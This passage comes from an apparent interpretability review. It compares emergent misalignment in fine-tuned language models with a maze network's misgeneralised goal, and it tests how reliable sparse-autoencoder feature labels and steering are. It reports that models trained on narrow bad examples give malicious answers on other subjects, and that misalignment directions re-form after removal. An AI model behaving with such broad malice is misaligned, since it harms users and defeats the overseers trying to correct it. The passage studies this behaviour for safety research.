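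The result depended heavily on how Nadaf removed the directions. Removing them from the weight updates but not the activations had no effect. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning also failed. After one of these, about 97 per cent of the signal had re-formed in the directions Nadaf had cleared. Knowing which directions a failure uses is therefore not enough to remove it permanently from a trained model.

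A similar experiment on the mouse would remove a corner direction from the activations while the network learned to solve mazes. If the mouse became just as good at finding cheese in familiar mazes but never came to prefer the corner, that would show the skill can be learned without the preference. But Nadaf could find the directions before the harmful training began because the model already had them. The mouse's network started with random weights, so researchers would have to take the corner direction from a trained copy, and a retrained network might represent the corner along a different direction.

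### Why these failures may be more compact than the mouse's

Emergent misalignment is easier to locate than the mouse's failure in several respects. Researchers have a copy of the model from just before the fine-tuning, so they can look for what changed. Wang and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning was brief, the data narrow and the misbehaviour conspicuous, so misaligned features were likely to be among the most noticeable changes. The mouse developed its attraction to the corner during the same training in which it learned to navigate, and researchers have not compared the network with a copy from before the attraction formed.

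Researchers can also restrict fine-tuning to a small part of a model. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment with fine-tuning that could alter just one of a model's weight matrices, and only in the simplest possible way. If such a small change can cause broad misbehaviour, the model must already contain most of what the behaviour needs. We can't infer from this where unrestricted training would make the change, let alone where a network trained from random weights would store a goal.

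The failures also have different causes. The mouse received the correct reward throughout training, whereas the language models learned from bad examples and carried the bad behavior over to other subjects. The image classifiers resemble the mouse more in this respect, because their training labels were correct but happened to correlate with a misleading cue. However, a classifier makes a single decision about each image, so it can't show sustained, competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The misaligned language models remain coherent, so they haven't simply lost skill, but a malicious answer to one question isn't evidence of a goal pursued over many steps either.

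### Labels that fit only the usual examples

Any claim that a failure is located in a "persona" feature or an "up" channel also depends on the label being right. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*) tested how reliable feature labels are in Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available language model. They used existing sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by another language model.

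Some features worked as expected. One labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", actually responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of words and word parts. Three features in different layers had identical labels but responded to different parts of a text and had different effects on the model's output.

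The strength of the intervention mattered too. The unaltered model said its favourite sport was baseball. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the answer to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases don't show how common such problems are. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports more favourable results for the language model Gemma-2-9b. Selecting and labelling features more carefully closed most of the gap, on one measure, between steering with features and telling the model what to write about. Some of the unreliability may therefore come from poor selection rather than the features themselves.

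But even a well-chosen feature can have side effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared feature directions with random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. In three language models, the feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks and the random ones did not. Comparing an intervention with a random one of equal size is therefore not enough to show that the intervention affects only the intended behaviour. In the same experiments, some features had labels that described when they were active but not what they did. Strengthening features labelled as a model's disclaimers about being an AI gave one model a contemplative tone and made another tend to speak as "we".

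This problem affects the results on persona features less than it may seem, because Wang and colleagues selected the features by their effects, adjusted the strength for each one, and labelled them only afterwards. If the toxic persona feature were misnamed, it would still influence misbehaviour, but their explanation of why the effects of narrow training spread would be weaker.

The label matters more for channel 121 because it bears on where the failure begins. In most text, a feature that responds to "coff" looks just like a feature for coffee, and only an unusual word such as "coffin" distinguishes them. Similarly, only unfamiliar mazes can show whether channel 121 represents "the cheese is up" or "the mouse is about to go up".
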